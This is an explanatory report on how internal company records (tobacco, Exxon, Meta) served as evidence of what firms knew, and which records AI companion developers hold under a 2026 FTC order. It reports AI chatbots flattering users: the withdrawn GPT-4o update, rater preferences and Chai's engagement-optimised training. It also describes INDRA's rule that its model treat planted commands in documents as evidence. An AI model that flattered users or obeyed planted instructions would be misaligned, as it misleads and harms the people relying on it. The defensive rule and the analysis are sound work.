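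The private documents from these years are less damning than one might expect. A 1995 slide deck called nicotine only one of several causes of smoking. An internal paper from 1996 concluded that classifying nicotine as addictive might be good for public health but "does not appear to be good science". The Addiction Consensus Group, a team of company pharmacologists and psychologists set up in 2000, decided that nicotine was "not the sole determinant of smoking behavior" and gave similar weight to a smoker's psychology and social circumstances.

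At least some Philip Morris staff in the 1990s apparently doubted the claim that the company disputed in public. A search only for admissions would have missed this. Their doubts don't excuse the earlier denials, and many outside scientists now agree that smoking has several causes. But the doubts make "the company knew nicotine was addictive" too simple for the period the study covers, partly because people used the word "addictive" in different ways.

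The same difficulty is likely with AI companions. Staff might sincerely reject the word "addiction" while recording that some users cannot stop, lose sleep or withdraw from friends. A search of a developer's files should therefore cover descriptions of that behaviour as well as the word itself.

### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Supran and colleagues had numerical predictions they could test against later events, which most archive researchers lack. They collected 32 internal Exxon and ExxonMobil documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that company scientists had written or co-written between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 usable forecasts of global temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the 16 forecasts, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside research that the scientists had passed along.

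The researchers converted the old graphs into numbers and compared them with measured temperatures up to 2019. One test compared predicted and actual warming per decade. A second compared warming with the change in radiative forcing, roughly the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, which separates a model's physics from its assumptions about how much fuel people would burn. A forecast passed if it differed from the measured trend by no more than the margin of error.

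Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The pass rate ranges from 63% to 83%, depending on the test and the counting method.

The team also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than predicting no warming scores zero. They then compared the average scores with those of 18 academic and government forecasts published between 1970 and 2007, which other researchers had already scored.

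| Measure | ExxonMobil's 16 forecasts | 18 independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted warming per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill, warming relative to forcing | 67% | 69% |

Some forecasts were poor. The earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored 22% on one measure and below zero on the other. But the company's scientists forecast about as well as their contemporaries, and none of them suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. In ten internal reports and one published paper, they also estimated when this warming would become detectable. The middle estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

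This is strong evidence that the company had identified the hazard and knew its approximate size. ExxonMobil's reply addresses only the science, not the public statements. The company said its understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. The comparison with independent forecasts largely supports that, but it also makes it harder to explain why Raymond was still describing climate models as "completely unproven" in 1999.

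### Selection, quotation and hindsight

Critics of document research can fairly object that lawyers chose the documents. A company's lawyers decide what to hand over and withhold whatever they consider privileged, and the other side's lawyers pick the most damaging pages as exhibits. Elias and colleagues excluded files the company had restricted as privileged or as trade secrets, and they warn that the archive is fragmentary and that they may have missed relevant documents.

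Large releases reduce selection bias because a researcher can read the routine files around an exhibit. With a small collection, a researcher can at best use everything available. Supran and colleagues used every public internal ExxonMobil document on human-caused warming that they knew of, including those the company had posted. They can't rule out that unreleased memos expressed more scepticism or more alarm.

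Employees also shape the archive before any lawsuit, when they decide what to write down. Akselrad and Proctor say that by the 1970s cigarette makers realised outsiders might one day read their files, and required guarded language in memos. Industry lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing". A reassuring memo may therefore have been written for a future jury, and the absence of a written warning is weak evidence that a company didn't know of a harm.

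The researchers have their own interests too. Two of the three researchers behind the Exxon study had given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues had funding from Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund. Proctor testifies for plaintiffs against cigarette makers. They disclose the legal work in their papers. It is a good reason to want published search terms and links to the original documents, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

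Striking phrases cause a different kind of error, because an option quoted alone can sound like a decision. In August 1969 a Monsanto task force met to discuss PCBs, industrial chemicals that were turning up throughout the environment. The notes contain the words "sell the hell out of them". According to ToxicDocs, an archive run by Columbia University and the City University of New York, this was one of three options on a list, along with going out of business and keeping PCBs for controlled uses.

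Researchers can find out what the phrase meant by checking what happened next. According to ToxicDocs, Monsanto sold more PCBs over the following year and a half than ever before, which makes the phrase much more damaging than a stray remark at a meeting. Elias and colleagues likewise checked internal papers against news coverage, scientific literature and company statements, partly to confirm that Philip Morris had acted on the papers.

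Hindsight is harder to guard against. Anyone who knows that the planet warmed will find the 1977 briefing prophetic, and anyone who knows that a teenager died will read an earlier warning differently. The Exxon study protects against this in two ways. It scores every forecast the team could find, including the failures, so the team can't be accused of picking only the accurate ones. It also compares the company with other scientists of the time, which shows how much a well-informed person could have known then.

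A researcher with access to an AI companion developer's files could collect every risk the safety team rated before a launch and count how many materialised. This would address the complaint that safety teams issue hundreds of warnings and plaintiffs quote the one that came true. Executives had good reason to heed the warnings if three of five dangers rated as serious occurred, but little reason if only three of 200 did.

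### INDRA: searching the archives with a language model

No one can read these collections in full, since UCSF's alone has about 150 million pages. In September 2026, Akselrad and Proctor of Stanford University introduced INDRA, a free research tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to search and interpret them. It covers the UCSF library, ToxicDocs and several other collections, including an archive of Facebook documents.

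A researcher using INDRA first searches the documents by exact words, by meaning, or for every use of a phrase along with the words around it. Searching by meaning for one chemical term also finds memos that use another. The researcher then chooses which documents the model will read, up to about five scholarly books' worth at a time. INDRA splits larger selections into batches.

The model works only from the text of those documents and cannot look anything up online. INDRA labels statements that come from the model's general knowledge or go beyond a literal reading. A separate non-AI program checks each quotation against the source before the user sees the answer. The model must also indicate when the documents contain no evidence for a claim.

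These checks work well for quotations. When Akselrad and Proctor asked an ordinary version of Claude about the archives without giving it any documents, 65% of its answers contained quotations that they could not verify. They then gave INDRA and the ordinary model the same documents. INDRA invented none of its 3,643 quotations, while the ordinary model invented a handful. The ordinary model also attributed 5% to 9% of real quotations to the wrong document, compared with about 0.5% for INDRA.

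Interpretation is less reliable, since an answer can quote documents exactly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Akselrad and Proctor call one weakness the "gullibility problem", meaning that the model may treat claims in a deceptive document as true. In one test they gave it extracts from Exxon's employee magazines. Its answer described Exxon as having treated climate as a subject that was debated but taken seriously. They reject that reading, because by the 1980s Exxon was campaigning against the scientific consensus and the magazines were part of its messaging.

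The model's answers may also stress different passages when someone asks the same question twice, and a loaded first question can steer the rest of a session. Sycophancy, a trait that plaintiffs blame in AI companions, affects research tools as well. A lawyer who first asks how a company hid the danger may get a more damning account than one who asks what the company knew. Akselrad and Proctor limit session length so that users start afresh, and a careful user would ask the question in several ways.

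Other errors come from the scans. INDRA uses text that software has extracted from page images, and it warns the user when the text looks garbled. The warning may not appear if the software has substituted one real word for another, so a crucial sentence needs checking against the image. Tasker told UC Tech News that she also worries about AI spreading misinformation by taking corporate records out of context.

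INDRA's instructions tell the model to treat everything inside a document as evidence and never as a command, in case someone has planted a line telling an AI reader to clear the industry of blame. Tobacco memos rarely contain anything of the sort. A chatbot developer's records would test this safeguard severely because they would be full of commands written for language models, including the instructions that told its companions how to behave.

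## What internal documents proved in the social media cases

In 2026, two juries and a judge ruled on lawsuits that relied heavily on social media companies' internal research about young users. Those rulings are the closest precedents for what a chatbot developer's records might prove. The argument over this kind of evidence began in 2021, when a former employee gave Instagram's research to the press.

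### The Instagram research that Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the US securities regulator, and the newspaper published its articles that September. The most quoted pages were slides by Instagram's own researchers, one of which read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

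The researchers used focus groups, diaries and online surveys. In one 2019 project, they worked closely with 40 teenagers and surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. Survey respondents reported which problems they had and whether Instagram made each one better, made it worse or had no effect. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed caused their problems and had no comparison group that stayed off Instagram.

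Meta objected that the press had reported the findings selectively and that some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers. The "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues. For 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The newspaper had also reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram. Meta said this came to about 1% of everyone surveyed.

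Meta was right about the denominators, and the slide's wording did overstate the result, although Meta's own researcher wrote it. The complaint about sample size is weaker. Forty interviews are enough to show that staff had heard about a problem directly from users, though not how common it was. If 32% of 40 randomly chosen people report a problem, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 46%. Even 1% of 2,500 is about 25 teenagers who told the company that their suicidal thoughts began on its product. The research is good evidence that Meta had identified the hazard and seen it in users, but not that Instagram was the cause.

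### Béjar's survey and the published prevalence figures

Arturo Béjar ran the Facebook engineering team responsible for user protection until 2015, and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He helped develop a survey that asked users what had happened to them on Instagram in the past seven days, which about 238,000 people answered in 2021. One in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances that week, and about 28% of all users said they had witnessed bullying.

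Meta's public reports gave a very different impression. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of content views on Instagram were of bullying and harassment that broke its rules. Meta calls this measure prevalence.

The two figures can both be accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each look at 100 posts a day. In a week they view 700,000 posts, and at a prevalence of 0.05%, 350 of those views are of bullying. If those 350 views are spread at random, about 295 people (30%) see at least one bullying post. If they fall on just 35 people, ten each, only 3.5% of users see any. A parent therefore can't work out from prevalence alone how likely a child is to see bullying.

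The measures also count different things. Meta's figure covers only content that breaks its rules, while users count whatever hurt them. Instagram's staff knew of this difference. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a campaign group's list of court exhibits, includes an internal message from October 2018 about teenagers who "torment each other, often without violating standards".

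Meta replied that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and don't conflict, which is true but doesn't fully answer the criticism. The survey does have weaknesses, because people who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer and "unwanted" is a matter of judgement. But Meta would find it harder to explain why it published only the measure that produced the very small number.

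In New Mexico's case against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's published reports neither disclosed the risks to young users nor corrected the company's misrepresentations (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He relied partly on an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems, not how often those problems occur. The reports were also hard to find, with no direct link from Meta's home page to the section that held them.

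### What the juries and the judge had to decide

Three sets of proceedings reached trial in 2026. New Mexico's had two phases, one before a jury and one before the judge alone.

| Case | Who decided | Central question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Jury, 25 March | Were the companies negligent, and did they fail to warn of a danger they knew or should have known about? | Yes to every question; $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages |
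| New Mexico against Meta, first phase | Jury, 24 March | Did Meta mislead users about the risks, and how many under-18s did this affect? | 75,000 violations; $375 million in civil penalties |
| New Mexico against Meta, second phase | Judge, 6 August | Did Meta create a public nuisance, and what should it do about it? | Yes; $567 million fund and new safeguards |
| Oakland, four states against Meta | Nobody | The jury never reached a verdict | Settlement on 26 August, with no admission of wrongdoing |

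K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap were also defendants but settled before the trial. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2026), Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta's request for judgment without a trial on the claims of negligence and failure to warn.

Jurors answered the same seven questions about each company on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The third was whether the company knew, or should reasonably have known, that its platform (Instagram or YouTube) was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when minors used it in a foreseeable way. The fourth was whether the company knew or should have known that users would not realise the danger. Jurors answered "yes" to every question on both forms.

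These answers don't establish that either company knew. A juror who thought Meta's executives were merely careless could have answered yes to both questions. The punitive damages are better evidence, because California doesn't allow them for carelessness alone. *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, from the plaintiffs' firm Social Media Victims Law Center, reports that Kuhl's later ruling upheld the conclusion that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for children's safety.

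That ruling came on 9 June, when Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that she rejected their argument based on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that both companies filed appeals in July. Meta's spokesperson told MediaPost (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*) that the plaintiff's theory was an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. An appeal court that agreed could overturn the verdict without rejecting what the documents showed about the companies' knowledge.

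The New Mexico jury had a different task because the state was suing Meta for deception. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the state used internal messages and documents to argue that Meta repeatedly ignored warnings, and that the jury reached its verdict in less than a day.

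In the second phase, Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta had unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the whole public. He concluded that the state had proved its case under both common law and New Mexico's nuisance statute, which also requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". He ordered Meta to pay for five years of measures such as screening and treatment, rather than the 15 the state's expert proposed, and reduced the sum because other companies shared the blame. The order also restricts Meta's AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

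New Mexico also won a separate privacy case against Meta. In September a jury found over 43 million violations in what the company had told users about their personal data, and in October a second judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge concluded the deception was intentional and executives had consistently misled users. Meta expects to win on appeal. The case wasn't about harm to children, but it suggests that a gap between public promises and internal practice can become very expensive when a jury counts violations in the millions.

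The Oakland trial could have led a federal jury to decide what Meta knew. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were seeking extensive damages and changes to how Facebook and Instagram operate, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Opening arguments in Meta's federal trial over child safety to begin* (2026). Béjar, an early witness, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, according to Ruwitch's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Barely a week after the trial opened, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. It denied the allegations, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The size of the payment may reflect how Meta rated its chances, but it is not a finding about what Meta knew.

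### Which documents carried weight

Jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can be certain which exhibits persuaded them. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, says the verdicts exposed a significant gap between the companies' safety claims and the internal evidence jurors reviewed. Biedscheid's written findings are a better guide to individual documents because they cite exhibits by number.

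He relied most on internal research that measured a harm or linked it to a feature. In August 2022, Meta staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were using it at hours when most people sleep. In a June 2019 test of Instagram's recommendations, staff found that 26% of the accounts it suggested to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse, belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in October 2020 that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. The last two figures are especially damaging because Meta's own software made the recommendations.

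"Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 Meta presentation, drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of the company's own studies. It states that the parts of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight are still immature in teenagers, which leaves them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. It also describes approval as a huge reward for teenagers, explains that notifications and likes keep them coming back, and includes a diagram in which fewer notifications lead to less time spent. The state did not need to combine one team's knowledge of adolescent psychology with another team's knowledge of product design, because Meta's researchers had already put both in one presentation.

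Several witnesses also described a 2018 internal report in which Meta staff called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". Biedscheid cited this testimony in his findings on what Meta knew.

Growth targets for minors got more press attention, but they suggest a motive and don't show that anyone knew the product was hurting young users. The Tech Oversight Project lists a 2016 email stating that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. Slides from September 2018 put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at roughly $270. These documents show that the company wanted young users, which makes it hard to argue that their presence was a surprise. Biedscheid's findings about Meta's knowledge cite the research and not the growth targets.

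Evidence that a company rejected a safety measure can be stronger, but only if it shows who rejected it. YouTube slides from February 2018 concluded that autoplay might be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night could help, but the slides alone don't show what executives decided. The state attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 offered a more complete example. They alleged that staff wanted to keep a ban on camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and that Zuckerberg refused in April 2020, saying that there was clear demand and that he had seen no data showing harm. If accurate, the allegation shows who made the decision and why.

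An executive's reply to a warning, or sometimes the lack of one, is valuable for the same reason. On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other senior executives about how many users were having harmful experiences and how rarely reporting them led to any action. He later told the Senate that Zuckerberg never answered, though Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, met him to discuss it. The meeting leaves little doubt that a senior executive heard the warning, whereas an unanswered email is weak proof that the recipient read it.

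The most quotable exhibits may be the least informative. In a September 2020 chat, one Meta employee called Instagram a drug and another joked, "We're basically pushers." A jury would remember the line, but it contains no measurement or decision, and it is hard to tell whether the employees had any special knowledge without knowing their jobs.

### How the companies' replies held up

Meta's best defence was to dispute causation. Its experts in New Mexico testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Meta also pointed to other causes of poor mental health, and the judge agreed that young people in the state face many, including abuse, violence and poor neighbourhoods.

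The state relied mainly on evidence from outside the company to show that social media caused harm. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and adjusted for the other influences it recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with at least one concern. Another expert, Jean Twenge, described experiments in which people who reduced or gave up social media became less lonely and depressed. Clinicians and teachers described what they saw at work.

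Biedscheid accepted this evidence and found that Meta's experts had applied too restrictive an analysis. The numbers are still open to doubt, because Ward could adjust only for influences that the survey had measured, and unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more. His estimates also cover social media in general, and a study cited in the judgment found that more American teenagers used YouTube (73%) and TikTok (57%) daily than Instagram (50%) or Facebook (20%). The judge answered that a cause need not be the only one, and that local educators had named Instagram as their biggest problem. His findings on causation draw little on Meta's internal records. The main item from the company's own data is that the heaviest 1% of Facebook's teenage users in the state spent at least 290 minutes a day on it.

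The complaint about context is sometimes justified. The Tech Oversight Project calls the exhibits "smoking-gun evidence" that companies addicted children with no regard for known harms. But its list includes a February 2018 Meta document in which staff noted that Facebook use was associated with lower well-being and that the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time. Quoting only the first finding would be misleading. The list also shows YouTube employees worrying about teenagers' sleep and asking whether the company should do more. Even if little came of it, their concern conflicts with the claim that companies had no regard for harm.

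But context doesn't always help the company. Meta itself submitted the 2022 presentation with the 18.3% figure as an exhibit in the New Mexico case. Biedscheid also credited Meta with significant improvements for teenagers during the litigation and acknowledged that its platforms are useful to many people, but neither point changed his conclusion about what Meta had known earlier.

### What transfers to AI companions

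A California jury in a chatbot case is likely to face nearly the same question about knowledge as the jurors in Los Angeles, because both would apply the state's negligence law. The same kinds of records should therefore matter: an estimate of harm among teenagers, a test that links the harm to a feature, and a named executive's decision about the fix. A chatbot developer's prevalence figures could also mislead in the same way as Meta's, because the share of messages containing something dangerous will be far smaller than the share of users who receive such a message.

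A major difference is who produces the words. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for what other people post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. In New Mexico, Biedscheid allowed the nuisance claim because it concerned the platforms' features and not third parties' content. A chatbot's maker generates the replies itself, so it is much harder to argue that somebody else was the speaker. Plaintiffs can base their case mainly on the conversation. They still have to deal with the First Amendment, and a developer may say that the user steered the conversation.

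The conversation also makes an individual case more concrete. K.G.M. had to connect years of scrolling to her mental health, whereas a bereaved family may be able to show the jury what a chatbot wrote the night their relative died. That doesn't prove what would have happened without the chatbot, but it narrows the argument to particular replies, which the developer could have tested in advance.

Survey statistics will be less help if the worst harms are rare. Suppose a companion contributes to a serious injury in one user in 100,000 each year. A survey of 2,500 people, the size of Instagram's, would almost certainly find no cases. One as large as Béjar's would find two or three on average, too few to separate from chance. No survey can reach a user who has died. A service with 20 million users would have about 200 such injuries a year, but only someone able to search the whole user base could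 find them. A developer's monitoring and complaint records therefore matter more than opinion surveys did in the Meta cases.

If the harm is rare, that could also rule out some legal claims. Biedscheid found a public nuisance because the harm had spread to schools, hospitals and police across New Mexico, and the state could support this with surveys of common problems such as depression and lost sleep. A few deaths, however terrible, may not interfere with a right shared by the whole community, but widespread dependence on companions might, though someone would have to measure it.

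Finally, Meta had studied its effects on teenagers for years before the verdicts, and those studies became the evidence against it. AI companion developers are younger and may have fewer such studies to disclose, but they have had the social media litigation to learn from. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers "on notice" that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers. A verdict about Instagram doesn't prove that anyone foresaw a particular danger in a chatbot, but it makes a developer's claim of ignorance less believable if the developer borrows a feature that the courts have already examined, such as notifications that call teenagers back to the app.

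## Which records an AI companion developer holds

The most important exhibits against Meta came from different parts of the company, including researchers who studied teenagers and staff who tested the recommendation system. Many teams at an AI companion developer also hold records. Some of these records, such as the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot, have no close equivalent at a social media company.

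In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to describe these records and hand over many of them. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The commissioners wanted to study the industry, not to build a case against any one firm. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* cites media reports that some companies had released companions without adequately evaluating, monitoring or mitigating the effects on children.

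### What the Commission's order covers

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered demands. Each company had 45 days to respond, and an official had to swear to the answers. A company that couldn't answer a question fully had to explain why, so the FTC should receive a sworn explanation even where the company's records have gaps.

The order defines its terms broadly. An AI companion is any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. That covers ChatGPT, regardless of how OpenAI markets it. A "negative impact" is any actual or potential adverse effect that relates even partly to the chatbot's replies, its design or how much people use it. A company therefore can't leave out a harm just because nobody has proved that the chatbot caused it.

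The FTC also asked about "common complaint topics", the ten subjects that users complain about most, apart from technical faults and anything the company already counts as a negative impact. If many users complain that they can't stop chatting, the company therefore has to report it even if it never regarded dependence as a negative impact.

"Research" includes A/B tests, analyses of users' behaviour and any outside study that the company knows of and has accessed. A developer that downloaded a paper on emotional dependence would have to disclose it, which could help prove that staff had read about the danger. "Documents" include drafts, Slack messages, tickets in work-tracking software and files on personal devices that employees used for work.

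Most of the order's demands go back only to January 2022, although those about behaviour rules, age restrictions and research have no start date. The figures cover only users in the United States. For most subjects, a company must produce only "Documents sufficient to show" the answer, which lets it choose them. It could hand over a final launch report and withhold the messages behind it. But the FTC wants every document about concerns raised by employees.

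The table below lists the records in order, from a product's first plan to its withdrawal. It shows who usually writes each one, but job titles vary, and one person at a small company may do several of these jobs. The last column uses short names for the six questions.

| Stage | Record | Usual author | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Business plans, investor presentations | Executives, growth staff | Fix and decision (the motive) |
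| Design | Behaviour rules | Policy staff, lawyers | Hazard identified; fix and decision |
| Training | Rater guidelines, reward choices | Researchers, engineers | Hazard identified; link to product |
| Testing | Red-team reports | Safety staff, outside testers | Hazard identified |
| Launch | Launch review | Safety and product leads | Hazard identified; who was told; fix and decision |
| Operation | System prompts | Engineers, character designers | Link to product; fix and decision |
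| Operation | A/B tests | Data scientists | Link to product; fix and decision |
| Operation | Classifier flags | Software, using thresholds that staff set | Seen in users |
| Operation | Human review notes | Moderators, contractors | Seen in users; who was told |
| Operation | Complaints | Users, parents, support staff | Seen in users; who was told |
| Operation | Incident reports | Engineers, safety staff | Seen in users; link to product; fix and decision |
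| Operation | Board papers and minutes | Executives, company secretary | Who was told; fix and decision |
| Operation | Public statements and their drafts | Communications staff, lawyers | What the public was told |
| Withdrawal or sale | Closure decisions, disclosures to buyers | Executives, lawyers | Who was told; fix and decision |

### Design and training

A business plan can show why a company wanted people to talk to its chatbot for longer. The FTC asks for plans to increase the frequency or length of chats, including presentations to investors, and for any connection the company has drawn between revenue and use. Each company must also report its monthly revenue from users aged under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 24, and 25 or over.

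For the same age groups, the companies must report how many people use the product each day and month, how many sessions they have and how many minutes they spend. The FTC wants the 75th and 95th percentiles as well as the median, because the median alone doesn't show how much the heaviest users use the product. These figures could show how much a company would lose by limiting teenagers' use, though they don't show that anyone came to harm. A company that reports revenue from under-13s will also struggle to claim that it didn't know it had users that young.

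Behaviour rules set out what a chatbot may and may not write. The most specific demand about them concerns sexual content. Each company must explain how it decided whether to allow, forbid or change the amount of sexual conversation, including with minors, and how it trained its products on the subject. It must also show, with statistics by age group, how those decisions affected the amount of sexual content minors received. A full answer would connect the meeting that approved a policy to the replies teenagers saw.

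The rules affect a model partly through training. Developers commonly pay people to score sample replies, then train the model to produce replies that would score well. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) explains that these raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which teaches the model to flatter. Written guidelines telling raters to mark down flattery would therefore show that the developer had recognised the problem. If the guidelines rewarded warmth and never mentioned flattery, a plaintiff could argue that the developer had built flattery into the model.

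Some developers also train their systems on data from users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this for its chatbot app. The team trained a second model on users' behaviour to predict which replies people would find engaging. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the system rejected those that the second model gave low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%.

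Chai's researchers presented longer conversations as a success. Their report is an unusually clear public record of what a company trained its chatbot to do, and other developers may have similar reports in their files. A plaintiff would also need evidence of what happened to the people who had these conversations, because a longer conversation is not itself an injury.

### Testing and approval

Before a launch, a red team tries to make the model behave badly. The FTC asks how each company did this testing and whether it differed by age group. A red-team report alone doesn't show whether anyone senior read it.

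The launch review is more informative because somebody has to weigh the test results and decide. For each version of a product, the companies must list:

- the harms they looked for, and the measures and thresholds they used;
- every mitigation measure they considered or tested, and why they rejected any of them;
- the job titles and expertise of the people responsible for approving the release.

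The thresholds matter because the company normally sets them before it sees the results. If the company launched a model that had failed its own test, no expert is needed to show that the result was bad. A threshold that the company changed the week before launch would be at least as important.

The job titles help to establish whether an approver had enough authority to count as a managing agent, the test for punitive damages in California, but they don't identify the person. The FTC does ask for the names of the people who carried out and supervised research, so the order could identify the scientist who found a problem but not the executive who released the product.

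OpenAI has published an account of its decision to launch a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days, in April 2025, because the model had become excessively flattering. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI said that A/B tests of the update had gone well, although some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company considered holding the update back but launched it because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

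This account shows that OpenAI had a warning and a chance to delay. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew how flattering the model was, because the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, even though the company had been aware of the risk for a while. The internal file could show who made the decision and what the testers wrote.

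### After launch

A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers can change it in minutes without retraining the model, so investigators need every dated version to tell which instructions applied during a particular conversation. Georgetown Law reports that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the April update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The FTC asks for the prompts and filters used for the 25 characters most popular with each age group.

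A/B tests are the best internal evidence of what a product does to people. Because users are assigned to versions at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the product. If Chai had also counted distressed conversations in its groups of 10,000, it could have learned whether the more engaging chatbot led to more of them. The companies must give the start and end dates of any research on harm or engagement, along with its findings and any recommendations.

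According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged. It also keeps each chat with the user's profile and details such as their internet address. A classifier flag shows that software detected something, but not that a person knew about it. A human reviewer's note would be much better proof that the company knew about a particular user.

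If there is no note, an access log might show whether anyone at OpenAI opened Adam Raine's conversations after the monitoring system flagged them, as his parents allege it did. The FTC asks which people can see users' data and what a company does to log and audit their access.

Complaints show what users and parents told the company. Monthly figures should count complaints received separately from those escalated, investigated or resolved. They should also include separate counts of complaints suggesting that a user is under 13 or that a minor has been harmed. If the company received far more complaints than it escalated, that would suggest many never got past support staff, which weakens the case that executives knew of the harm but strengthens the case that they were careless.

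The FTC also wants all documents about concerns that employees or contractors raised, including the company's analysis and any fix it considered. Of the FTC's demands, this one is the most likely to produce both a warning and the company's reply to it. Including contractors matters because they may be the ones who read the worst conversations.

After a serious failure, staff may write an incident report or post-mortem that covers what went wrong, when they noticed it and what they changed. A post-mortem written after an injury can't prove what the company knew beforehand unless it lists the warnings that staff missed, as good ones often do. A company must give the date, the user's age group and the action it took for every reply it has connected with a harm.

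Board papers and minutes can show that directors heard about a risk. None of the 23 demands lists them by name, a serious gap in an otherwise thorough order.

### Withdrawal and sale

Companies usually record why they withdraw a feature. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, due to start on 24 November 2025, still let them use other features. Company records of that decision could show what prompted the ban and how long executives had been considering it. If executives had discussed the same ban a year earlier, they had a fix available throughout that year.

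A sale also produces records. By October 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy court in Delaware, trying to sell its platform. The Illinois Attorney General and 41 other attorneys general complained that the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble but had not told the court, the states or its users. Sellers have a reason to be frank with bidders, who may walk away or sue if they discover a hidden problem. If the states are right, those disclosures may be the most candid existing summary of the company's failures.

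Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that, according to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. These records might show whether the company trained its models on minors' private conversations, including those of Sewell Setzer. His mother's case was settled and dismissed in October without resolving that question.

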